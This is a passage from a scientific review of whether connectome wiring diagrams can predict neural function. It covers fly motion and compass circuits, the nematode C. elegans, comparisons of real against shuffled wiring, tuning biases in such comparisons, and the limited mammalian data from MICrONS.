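*Linking structure and function* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Methods*, argues that fly connectomes already show that researchers can predict function from structure. These two models support that claim for the circuits they cover, but both needed information beyond the structure, including which connections excite and which inhibit. Lappalainen and colleagues also supplied a task, and Shiu and colleagues chose sensory neurons whose role experimenters already knew.

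Neither model includes a body, but Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that detailed simulations of the fly's body now make models of the whole animal conceivable. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of *C. elegans* with simulated bodies reproduce specific behaviours. They add that researchers do not yet consistently connect brain models to an interactive environment.

### The fly's compass

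In a third example, the circuit has to sustain its activity by itself. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) describes how "compass" neurons in the fly's brain track which way the fly is facing. The neurons behave as if they formed a ring, and at any moment a small group of neighbours is active. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The standard explanation is a ring attractor, in which nearby neurons excite one another to keep the bump going, while broader inhibition stops it from spreading.

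In theory, such a circuit needs very precise wiring. If some connections are a little too strong, the bump drifts towards them and the fly loses track of its heading. The measured wiring is noticeably irregular, so it was unclear whether it could support a working compass.

Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, started from the raw connectivity matrix without smoothing out its irregularities. As in the motion model, they fitted the missing parameters for each cell type rather than for each neuron or synapse. The network could hold a bump steady and move it correctly for a range of turning speeds. They also removed cell types one at a time in simulation to see what each contributes.

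This shows that irregular wiring can support an accurate compass once a few parameters have suitable values. The fitting procedure searched for values that would work, so the result doesn't show that the wiring guarantees an accurate compass. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) varied the unmeasured physiology and found that the real circuit held a bump of activity with only 42% of the parameter sets tried.

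The result may also depend on which wiring map is used. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of this circuit can differ about as much as the circuits of two flies, and that such differences are enough to make trained models of it fail.

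## What does a wiring diagram leave undetermined?

All the fly models needed physiological parameters, the properties of neurons and synapses that a connectome does not give. Modellers set them by training, took them from earlier experiments or searched for values that worked. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the fly connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect one another, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly.

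### What the map leaves out

The table combines gaps described in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* and *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

| Missing property | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Excitability | The same input can make one neuron respond strongly and leave another silent. |
| Strength and sign of each synapse | Two connections with ten synapses each can have very different effects. Some neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, so even the sign can be unclear. |
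| Time constants | A neuron that responds slowly can hold on to a signal or delay it, as the inhibition of T4 cells does in the fly's motion pathway. |
| Electrical synapses | These junctions pass current directly from one neuron to another. The nematode's connectome lists them, but most large connectomes do not. |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | These chemicals can spread beyond synapses, change how neurons respond, and carry signals between neurons that have no direct connection. |
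| Plasticity | Connections change with experience, whereas a connectome records one animal at one moment. |

More anatomical data would not fill all these gaps. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) note in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even when they include the best available data on connections. Modellers have to choose the remaining values themselves. They often adjust these values until the model works, which can bias comparisons with other wirings.

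### One connection, four behaviours

A single unit that excites itself is enough to show how much these values matter. Let r be its activity, w the weight of its connection to itself, and g its gain, meaning how strongly it responds to its input. Its activity changes according to

τ·dr/dt = −r + g·w·r.

After a brief input, the solution is r(t) = r(0)·exp(−(1 − gw)·t/τ). As long as gw is below 1, the activity decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − gw). Suppose a connectome gives w = 1, and τ is 20 milliseconds:

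| Gain | What happens after the input ends |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Activity decays with a time constant of 2τ, or 40 milliseconds |
| 0.9 | Activity decays with a time constant of 10τ, or 200 milliseconds |
| 1 | Activity stays where it is |
| 1.1 | Activity grows, multiplying by about 2.7 every 200 milliseconds |

The wiring is the same in every row, but the unit's response to an input decays quickly, decays slowly, persists indefinitely or keeps growing. A small error in the gain matters more the closer the gain is to 1. Raising the gain from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the time constant, from 50τ to 100τ.

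A real circuit has many such loops and a separate gain for each neuron. This helps explain why the fly's compass wiring could hold a heading with some parameter sets but not others.

Inferring wiring from recorded activity has the same problem. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) points out that a change in the inferred connections may reflect a change in the network's activity rather than its anatomy. Network-wide bursts are especially misleading because they hide the local interactions between connected neurons.

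### What a few recordings add

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a connectome can determine when the physiology is unknown. They trained a "student" recurrent network to imitate a "teacher" network. The student had the same connections as the teacher but not its single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases. They adjusted the student's parameters until it reproduced the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether its other neurons also matched.

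Training the student on the teacher's task is often not enough to make its activity match the teacher's. In a talk on the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that networks with the same connectome can perform the same task with different activity.

A tiny feedforward network shows how this can happen. Neurons A and B both receive an input x, and the output is the sum of their activity. Every connection has a weight of 1. In the teacher, A has a gain of 1.5 and B a gain of 0.5, so the output is 1.5x + 0.5x = 2x. A student with the two gains swapped also gives 2x for every input, but the activity of both its neurons is wrong. It would also mispredict the effect of a lesion, since silencing A reduces the teacher's output to 0.5x and the student's to 1.5x.

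Recording only A is enough to correct the student, because it shows that A's gain is 1.5, and the task then requires B's gain to be 0.5. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar likewise found, in much larger networks, that recordings from a few neurons let the student predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The same approach failed without the connectome.

The minimum number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the network's size. If 1,000 neurons all carry mixtures of the same three patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can reveal those patterns. Another 1,000 neurons that mix the same three patterns would also have to be predicted, but they would add no new patterns to find. The wiring is still necessary because it limits how each unrecorded neuron can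 combine the patterns it receives.

The researchers applied this approach to several teachers, two of which used the wiring of real fly circuits. One was the larva's circuit of motor and premotor neurons, which controls its muscles, and the other was the adult's compass. A circuit with many neurons can have simple activity. In the compass, a bump of activity keeps its shape as it moves around a ring of neurons, so its position largely determines how active each neuron is.

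Experimenters can also use the theory to estimate which neurons to record next to improve the predictions most. Suppose the tiny network had a third neuron, C, that alone produced a second output. The task would already determine C's gain, so recording C would add nothing, whereas recording either A or B would determine the gains of both. In general, recording a neuron is useful if the models that fit the existing data predict different activity for it and if the recording would also narrow down the activity of other neurons. Recording T4c in the fly's motion pathway was useful for this reason.

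These results seem less encouraging than the teacher–student test by Lappalainen and colleagues, in which sparse wiring and a shared task largely determined the activity. But the networks in that test were feedforward. In recurrent networks, signals pass through the same neurons repeatedly, so small differences in gain can build up, as they do in the unit that excites itself.

In both tests, the student also had a perfect map and the teacher's equations. A model of an animal has neither, so it may need more recordings than the theory suggests, and some errors may remain no matter how many neurons researchers record.

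### The nematode

The nematode *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to model from a wiring diagram. It has 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The map includes electrical synapses, and more than 75% of the connections recur from worm to worm, according to *Neural Interactome*. Yet nobody has turned the map into a convincing working model of the whole nervous system.

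A 2025 essay in Asterisk describes attempts to simulate a worm. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to virtual pokes on the head. The researchers had the wiring but not the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011 and later stalled for lack of data. Also in 2011, the researcher David Dalrymple, who planned to collect such data from living worms, predicted that the problem would be solved by 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012. At the time, the main way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which is practical for only about three neurons at once.

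Imitating behaviour can't replace these measurements. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to turn the activity of a network based on the worm's connectome into the walking of an adult fly. A worm has no legs, yet its wiring could be made to drive a fly's body, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring or physiology.

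Newer methods can record most of the neurons in a worm's head at once and identify each one. Researchers first compared such recordings with the connectome in 2021 and found no correlation, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. But those recordings captured only what the neurons happened to be doing at the time.

Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

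They compared these responses with a simulation that used the measured wiring, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about the neurons' physiology. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more. But across all pairs, the simulation had an R² below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their measurements, without adding any connections, the match improved but was still poor.

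Some of the missing signals travelled outside synapses. The neuron RID strongly activated three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to. The shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, often as quickly as neurons that use synapses.

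These signals can't explain the whole mismatch, because the simulation also predicted the mutants' responses poorly, although somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. Incorrect assumptions about physiology may explain part of it. The experiment also had limits, since the worms were immobilised and their genetic modifications made them much less active than normal.

The same laboratory later had much more success with the same wiring. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model fitted directly to the responses in these experiments, with connections only where the worm has synapses. For worms left out of the fitting, the model's predictions correlated with the measured responses 92% as strongly as responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. If the correlation between groups were 0.5, the model's would be about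 0.46. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several others. Allowing connections absent from the connectome did not improve its predictions.

This fits the main finding of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, that a connectome is much more useful when researchers combine it with recordings. It also suggests that most signals in the worm travel along its wiring. But a fitted model could represent a neuropeptide signal as an indirect chain of synapses and still predict the response correctly. Matthew Creamer, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be very important for particular pairs of neurons, and that differences between animals could hide some of it.

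Recordings have also improved models of smaller parts of the worm's nervous system. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) combines the connectome with physiological parameters estimated from whole-brain imaging and electrical measurements. With realistic inputs, the model reproduces the seemingly random switching of the neurons that control forward and backward movement.

A model of the whole worm would need still more data. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* that some neurons encode different aspects of behaviour when the animal's internal state changes. A model fitted in one state may therefore fail in another. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that existing datasets are still too small for whole-worm models.

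### Two maps of the same fly

Connectomes also contain errors. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila compared nine versions of the compass circuit. Four came from different flies, and the other five used data from some of those flies but changed one step in making the map, such as the software that detects synapses or the rule for discarding weak connections.

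A score from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) measures how differently two wiring maps distribute synapses around the fly's compass. The two most similar flies differed by 0.108. Changing the synapse-detection software for a single fly produced a difference of 0.084 or 0.090, depending on the comparison, or about 80% of the difference between those two flies. In another fly, further proofreading changed the map by 0.104. Most of the maps of different flies also came from different laboratories using different methods, so some of the apparent variation between flies is probably measurement error.

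The researchers then trained networks with each fly's wiring to remember a heading. With their original wiring, the networks were typically off by 0.3° to 1.6°. When they transferred the trained parameters to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82° to 92°, no better than guessing, which gives an average error of 90°.

They also trained a second set of networks with random disturbances, to make them less sensitive to small changes. They then transferred these networks' parameters to a different map and refitted about 30 gains, one for each cell type.

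| What differed between the maps | Median error after transfer | Median error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of connections, same fly | 45° | 8° |
| Synapse-detection software, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| The fly | 88° | 57° |

New gains could therefore compensate for different filtering, but usually not for a different synapse detector or a different fly.

The transfers failed partly because the networks trained without disturbances remembered by holding their activity steady through a precise balance, like the unit with a gain of exactly 1. Changing all their weights by just 1% raised the error from below 1° to between 10° and 28°. A model can therefore depend on details of a wiring map that are smaller than the map's measurement errors, so the failed transfers don't show that the flies' circuits work differently.

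Compass circuits in real flies may be less finely balanced. In recordings from 15 flies, the compass drifted in darkness and stayed much closer to the true heading when the fly could see a bright cue. A circuit that is regularly corrected by what the fly sees does not need to store the heading perfectly. The networks trained with disturbances were also more robust, but they were less accurate, even on their own wiring.

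### Fifty networks, different explanations

Even with a single wiring diagram, the explanation can depend on which trained network a researcher examines. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) ran the same experiments on all 50 of Lappalainen and colleagues' motion-vision networks. The T4c cells in these networks had already been found to form three clusters.

In one experiment, Dhawan silenced the output of the motion-detecting cells T4 and T5, showed each network eight clips of moving stripes, and counted how often the silenced network still estimated nearly the same motion as the intact one.

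| Clips on which the estimate survived | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 40 |
| 3 or 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 |

A researcher who examined only one of the last two networks could have concluded that T4 and T5 hardly matter. But T4 and T5 supply eight of the decoder's 34 inputs, so silencing them also removes information that the decoder had learned to use. The results from the other 40 networks therefore don't prove that the cells are essential for detecting motion.

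Another experiment avoided this problem by measuring the direction preferences of T4 and T5 themselves. Dhawan kept these cells and the first stages of the visual system active, silenced everything else, and then restored other cell types one at a time to find a small set that brought back the original preferences in at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes. Adding up to 15 cell types achieved this in 25 of the 50 networks. All 25 successful sets included Mi1, but only 17 included Mi4 and 16 included Mi9, although both are inputs to T4 in the standard account of motion detection. Restoring only the cell types that anatomists assign to the motion pathways worked in four networks.

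The answer also depended on the test. Dhawan studied six networks where the search had succeeded more closely, adding the requirement that the cells respond about as strongly as before. Only two of the six sets still passed.

Choosing the best-performing networks does not reliably solve the problem. Dhawan found no significant association between a network's recorded task error and the outcome of either experiment. Lower error was only weakly associated with more realistic direction preferences. Across all 50 networks, 190 of the 400 preferred directions were within 45° of those in real flies, compared with the 100 expected by chance.

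Dhawan recommends looking for stimuli on which the networks disagree and comparing the networks' responses with recordings from flies. This would help researchers choose among the 50 networks, but it can't correct an error they all share. Real flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light-to-dark gradients, and they turn the other way when the pattern is reversed. None of the 50 networks reproduced the response to both versions.

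## Does the real wiring do better than shuffled wiring?

Using a connectome in a model makes the network sparse, reduces the number of free parameters and fixes which neurons connect to which. To test whether the specific connections matter, researchers also build models with null wirings, which are shuffled or rewired versions of the connectome. If these models do just as well, the benefit came from the sparsity or the smaller number of parameters, not from the brain's particular arrangement.

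Lappalainen and colleagues' motion-vision networks could predict which neurons detect direction only if they included data on which individual cells connect. Most of the 2026 comparisons instead measure how well a network performs a task. A fly's wiring could be worse than shuffled wiring at some task and still be the right wiring for predicting what the fly's neurons do.

### What a shuffle keeps

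Suppose neuron A connects to B, and C connects to D. A swap replaces these connections with A to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps its degree, meaning its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but some neurons have new partners. Repeating this millions of times produces a degree-preserving null wiring. Other shuffles preserve fewer features or different ones.

| Null wiring | What it keeps | What an advantage for the real wiring would suggest |
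|---|---|---|
| Random connections | The number of neurons and connections | Something about the arrangement matters, perhaps only that some neurons have many more connections than others |
| Degree-preserving swaps | Each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections | The choice of partners matters |
| Shuffles among pairs of neurons at similar distances | The mix of short and long connections | The arrangement matters beyond the brain's preference for short connections |
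| Swaps that spare sensory and motor connections | Every connection that leaves a sensory neuron or reaches a motor pathway | The wiring between the senses and the motor pathways matters |
| Shuffles within a cell type | The connections between cell types | Individual cells of the same type have different roles |

Rewiring can also change which connections are strong, an effect that accounts for 28% to 75% of the advantage of adult human connectomes in a comparison by Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*

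The choice of shuffle can decide the result. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) simulated the evolution of animals that search for food. Some had brains based on a compressed fly connectome, and others had shuffled versions of it. After each wiring had evolved separately for 600 generations, the connectome scored about 0.2 fitness points lower than both a degree-preserving shuffle and another standard shuffle.

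The two shuffles had created a shortcut. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the output from smell receptors goes directly to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. In the shuffled versions, nearly 11% did, so an animal could react to a smell in a single step. When Park kept all the connections leaving the sensory neurons and all those reaching the command neurons, and shuffled only the connections in between, the average difference shrank to 0.002 with one method and 0.074 with the other. Both were within Park's equivalence margin of 0.10. Adding the shortcut to the connectome raised its fitness by 0.44. The standard shuffles had therefore scored higher because this task rewards quick reactions, and the wiring between the senses and the command neurons made little difference on average.

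### Recognising images with short connections

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) tested whether the fly's wiring performs well for its length. Long connections use an animal's energy and are harder to grow. The researchers attached a simulated eye to a map of 139,255 fly neurons, let activity spread along the connections for three steps, and took the network's output from the Kenyon cells, a group of neurons involved in learning. Training adjusted the strength of each connection.

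The networks had to tell blue from yellow, circles from stars, and which of two colours had more dots when both covered the same total area. Every wiring was almost perfect at colour. On the other two tasks, the results depended on which limits the shuffle respected:

| Null wiring | Same total length as the real wiring? | Same mix of short and long connections? | Accuracy compared with the real wiring |
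|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections sent to random targets | No | No | Higher |
| The same, with connections then removed to save length | Yes | No | Higher |
| Synapses shuffled among pairs at similar distances | Yes | Yes | Slightly lower |
| Real partners, with synapse counts shuffled | Yes | Yes | Slightly lower |

With shapes, for example, the network with the real wiring was right 64% of the time, and the one with random targets was right 70% of the time. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is an efficient compromise between accuracy and wiring length. Their results support this if a brain has to keep the real mix of short and long connections. But the network in the second row used no more total length than the fly and was still more accurate, so a limit on total length alone can't explain why the fly isn't wired that way.

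The long connections may also have helped partly because of the three-step limit. In the networks with random targets, activity had reached nearly every neuron by the second step, while in the real wiring it spread more gradually. The researchers made only one network of each kind, so it is unclear how much the small differences would vary between shuffles. They also measured length as the straight line between two cell bodies, which only roughly matches the fibre's actual length.

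### A fly's nervous system learns to add

The strongest result in favour of the real wiring comes from tasks that flies don't perform. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) built a network from the complete nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections. They used only the pattern of connections, ignoring synapse counts and whether each connection excites or inhibits. They started every connection at a random strength and adjusted the strengths through training. They trained the shuffled networks, which kept each neuron's number of connections, in the same way.

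In one task, the networks added two numbers with a sum of at most 100. In the other, they received simulated signals from the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another, and had to match the events to an English description. Each test item had two scenes, identical except for the order of events, and two descriptions. A network scored only if it matched both correctly, which would happen by chance one time in six.

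| Task | Real wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, on pairs of numbers not used in training | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Descriptions, averaged over four choices of input and output neurons | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Descriptions, one choice of input and output neurons, 20 rewired networks | 71.4% | 46.6% (best 58.9%) |

On addition, the worst of the four runs with the real wiring (78.8%) beat the best of the eight runs with shuffled wiring (72.5%).

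But much of the benefit did not depend on exactly how the fly's neurons are connected. Cho and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with about the same number of adjustable connections, and it scored only 8.7% on the descriptions. The rewired networks scored about 35 points higher, and the real wiring added another 17. The fully connected network had only 5,058 units, so the 35-point gain could come from having more units as well as from sparsity.

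It is also unclear which feature of the real wiring produced the 17-point advantage. In the fly, 29.9% of connections have a matching connection in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after rewiring. Rewiring also shortened the average path from sensory to output neurons, from 2.55 steps to 1.38. Testing against shuffled wiring that kept the two-way connections could show whether they account for the advantage. The researchers also chose their training settings for the language task using one particular selection of input and output neurons, and that selection later gave the largest advantage (26 points, compared with 12 to 16 for the others).

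The real wiring has also done well on more natural tasks. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a network with the fly's wiring learned to move a simulated fly's body from less experience than other networks needed. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested navigation without training the network. They took the neuron settings from Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model, applied them to a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, and placed the network in a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas, compared with 18% for a rewired network that kept each neuron's degree and signs, and about 7% for random walking.

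Both networks used identical settings, but a rewired network may need different settings to work well. The 18% is the result of rewiring the fly network and changing nothing else, so it doesn't measure how well the rewired network could do with settings chosen for it.

### An advantage that came from the starting point

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, showed how much this can matter. He briefly trained Lappalainen and colleagues' motion-vision model to report the direction of a moving edge. He first started both the real and the random wiring with parameter values from a network already trained on the real wiring. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring.

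Dhiman then gave both wirings the same random starting values:

| Starting values | Null wiring | Extra error of the null after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real wiring | Random | 0.184 |
| Random | Random | −0.002 |
| Random | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 |

The real wiring had an advantage in learning only when it was given a head start. It had also seemed to need much less neural activity, but most of that difference disappeared with the random start, and the rest disappeared when the real wiring was compared with shuffled wiring that kept each neuron's number of connections.

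This is good evidence that the original advantage was an artefact, but weak evidence that the wiring makes no difference. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, and their errors were all close to 0.5. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, a network would get the same score by always answering zero. The networks may therefore have learned too little for any wiring to help. The degree-preserving nulls also differed from the real wiring in at most a third of their connections, because Dhiman made about one swap for every six connections and each swap moves two. In the networks that Cho and colleagues rewired, only 0.6% of the original connections remained.

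### Three ways to tune a comparison

In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu studied the problem systematically. Liu compared three ways to choose the physiological parameters, which modellers often adjust until the real wiring works:

- **Transferred tuning** keeps the parameter settings with which the real-wiring model does the task well enough, and compares both wirings at those settings.
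- **Separate tuning** compares each wiring at its own best settings.
- **Data-limited tuning** does the same, but allows only settings that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

Suppose a model has to remember whether each odour came with a reward or a punishment, so that guessing scores 0.5, and the only unknown is how excitable its neurons are:

| | Low excitability | High excitability |
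|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A modeller who adjusts the excitability until the real wiring works will choose the low value and find the real wiring 0.3 ahead. If each wiring is tested at its own best excitability, they tie at 0.9. If measurements show that the animal's neurons are highly excitable, the shuffled wiring is 0.4 ahead. That result would mean that something else in the model is wrong, because the animal can do the task with its real wiring and the model cannot.

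### Two claims that survive and one that reverses

Liu applied this to the fly's compass and to its mushroom body, where flies learn about odours. An odour activates some of the roughly 5,200 Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from the odour. Dopamine neurons that signal reward or punishment weaken the connections that are active at the time, which changes how the fly later responds to the odour. The model fly learned 60 odours in a row, and its score was the share it still remembered correctly. Liu tried 200 combinations of seven unmeasured parameters in the mushroom body and 400 combinations of six in the compass.

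The table gives the score of the real wiring minus that of a null.

| Claim | Transferred tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping reward and punishment dopamine separate helps learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The layout of the compass helps it remember a heading | +0.72 | More than +0.59 | No suitable data |
| The output connections of Kenyon cells help learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

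The dopamine result is robust. Mixing up the connections of the reward and punishment neurons didn't clearly improve learning at any of the 200 settings. The compass result is stronger, because the rewired circuits could not hold a bump of activity at any of the 400 settings. The real circuit beat them at every setting where it worked. This was still true when Liu allowed swaps only between neurons with nearby cell bodies, so the advantage doesn't come only from avoiding implausibly long connections.

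More flexible tuning can weaken even the compass result. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* reports that networks with heavily shuffled compass wiring learned to hold a heading when training set a separate gain for each neuron. But they stored the heading on a distorted loop, while networks with the real wiring used a round ring. In an earlier study cited in that paper, the real wiring beat 24 of 30 shuffled versions that kept each neuron's number of connections. If the real wiring were no better than the shuffled versions, it would still rank at least that high about 23% of the time. So the layout seems necessary when a model has only a few settings for whole groups of neurons, but a model with enough free parameters can partly make up for the wrong wiring.

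The claim about Kenyon cells depends on what share of the active cells belong to the α′β′ subtype, which has not been measured. This subtype is one of three and makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In the shuffled wiring, Liu mixed the cells' output connections across subtypes, so it no longer mattered which subtype was active. With the real wiring, the model learned worse when a larger share of the active cells were α′β′. Transferred tuning and the search for the real wiring's best settings therefore both selected settings where few α′β′ cells were active.

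Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. When Liu kept only the parameter settings that met this condition, the shuffled wiring did better than the real wiring. The same reversal occurred with new parameter settings and newly shuffled wirings, where the restriction changed the real wiring's advantage from +0.12 to −0.07, although the second figure comes from only 11 settings.

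Imaging data give a better estimate of the α′β′ share of active cells. A typical odour activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 cells of the second subtype and 7% of the 2,489 cells of the third. That is about 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so the α′β′ share is about 44%. When Liu ran the model with shares around this value, the model with the real wiring remembered 51% of the odours, hardly better than guessing. It met Liu's criterion for learning at only 1 of 120 settings, compared with about a third for the shuffled wiring.

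Real flies learn about odours with the real wiring, so this result shows a fault in the model. The model might lack inhibition that acts differently on each subtype, or it might misrepresent what the α′β′ cells' outputs do. Adjusting the model until it worked had hidden the fault by keeping the α′β′ share far below the measured share.

### A false advantage from choosing good settings

Transferred tuning favours the real wiring even when the wiring makes no difference. Suppose that two wirings are equally good on average, and that across parameter settings their scores have the same spread σ (the standard deviation) and a correlation of ρ. A modeller keeps the fraction p of settings where the real wiring scores best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the real wiring's average in those settings is higher than its overall average by σλ, where

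λ = φ(α)/p.

Here α is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its right, and φ(α) is the height of the curve at that point. The null's average rises by only ρσλ, because a setting that suits one wiring only partly suits the other. The real wiring therefore appears to be better by

σλ − ρσλ = σ(1 − ρ)λ.

If the modeller keeps the best half of the settings, λ is about 0.8. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth raises λ to about 1.75 and the false advantage to about 0.09. If ρ is 1, the false advantage disappears because good settings help both wirings equally.

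Liu measured the bias with a placebo test, labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. With transferred tuning, the mislabelled wiring had an average advantage in all six kinds of shuffle, from about 0.015 in the mushroom body to 0.18 in the compass. A version of the formula for settings chosen by a separate behavioural criterion predicted these values to within 40%. The bias accounted for 0.18 out of an apparent advantage of 0.42 in one compass comparison, but only 0.016 out of the 0.09 in the mushroom body. The Kenyon-cell claim therefore reversed mainly because of the α′β′ share.

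Retraining doesn't always remove the problem. Liu rotated the wiring of Lappalainen and colleagues' motion-vision networks by 180 degrees, so that each network would process images as if they were upside down. A rotated network can estimate motion almost as well as the original, with a typical extra error of 0.07, if the decoder's output directions are also reversed. But with parameters and a decoder trained on the real wiring, its error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring and 5.74 for a null that scrambled the fine layout of the connections. A network that always output zero motion would have an error of 5.77. After 20,000 more training steps, the rotated wiring still had a higher error than the scrambled wiring, 5.60 compared with 5.47. A researcher who didn't know about the rotation would have concluded that a wiring nearly equivalent to the real one was worse than a scrambled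 one.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test compares the real wiring with a shuffled version that changes the feature in question and as little else as possible. For example, a test of whether two-way connections help a fly's network learn should use shuffled wirings that have fewer of them but similar path lengths and numbers of connections per neuron. One shuffled network is not enough, because networks shuffled in the same way can score very differently. The 20 rewired networks that Cho and colleagues tested on descriptions scored from 37% to 59%.

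Each wiring then needs its own tuning, from a starting point that favours neither, and enough training to learn the task. The same procedure can still affect different wirings unequally. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, compared the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* with altered versions at 96 combinations of settings. Like many researchers, they rescaled every network so that its feedback had the same nominal strength, but this multiplied the weights of some networks much more than others. The versions that performed better tended to be more sensitive to the settings, while the worm's own wiring was relatively insensitive. Anyone claiming that one wiring is "better" therefore has to say whether they mean a higher score at the best settings or a steadier score across many.

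To support a claim about an animal, the settings must also agree with what is known of its physiology, and the model with the real wiring must still do the task at those settings. None of these comparisons yet meets every condition. The compass result comes closest, but Liu had no independent measurements to narrow the model's settings. The dopamine result held under all three kinds of tuning, but it comes from the same mushroom-body model that barely learns when α′β′ cells make up 44% of its active Kenyon cells, the share implied by imaging. Confirming the result will take a model that can learn at that share.

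## Which constraints are available for mammalian and human brains?

Most of the comparisons between real and shuffled wiring used flies or worms, because no mammal has a complete map of its synapses. The largest complete map, of a male fruit fly, covers 166,700 neurons, whereas a mouse has about 70 million, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Models of mammalian brains can therefore use only partial constraints, such as the order of the visual areas, the connections within a small piece of cortex, or the rule that a neuron either excites or inhibits its targets.

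### What the maps cover

The most detailed data on a mammal's brain come from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a $100 million US effort to scan a cubic millimetre of mouse brain (The New York Times, 2025). Researchers recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The recordings cover an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons, according to *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. Other researchers have used the recordings to train a model, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the wiring map contains more than 200,000 cells and 0.5 billion synapses.

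Researchers modelling the fly and the worm needed recordings to choose among the solutions that the wiring allowed, so having both kinds of data from one animal is valuable. But the overlap is much smaller than one would expect from the totals. Researchers have matched only about 12,000 excitatory neurons between the recordings and the map (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks*). The map also covers only about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and cuts off every axon that crosses its edge.

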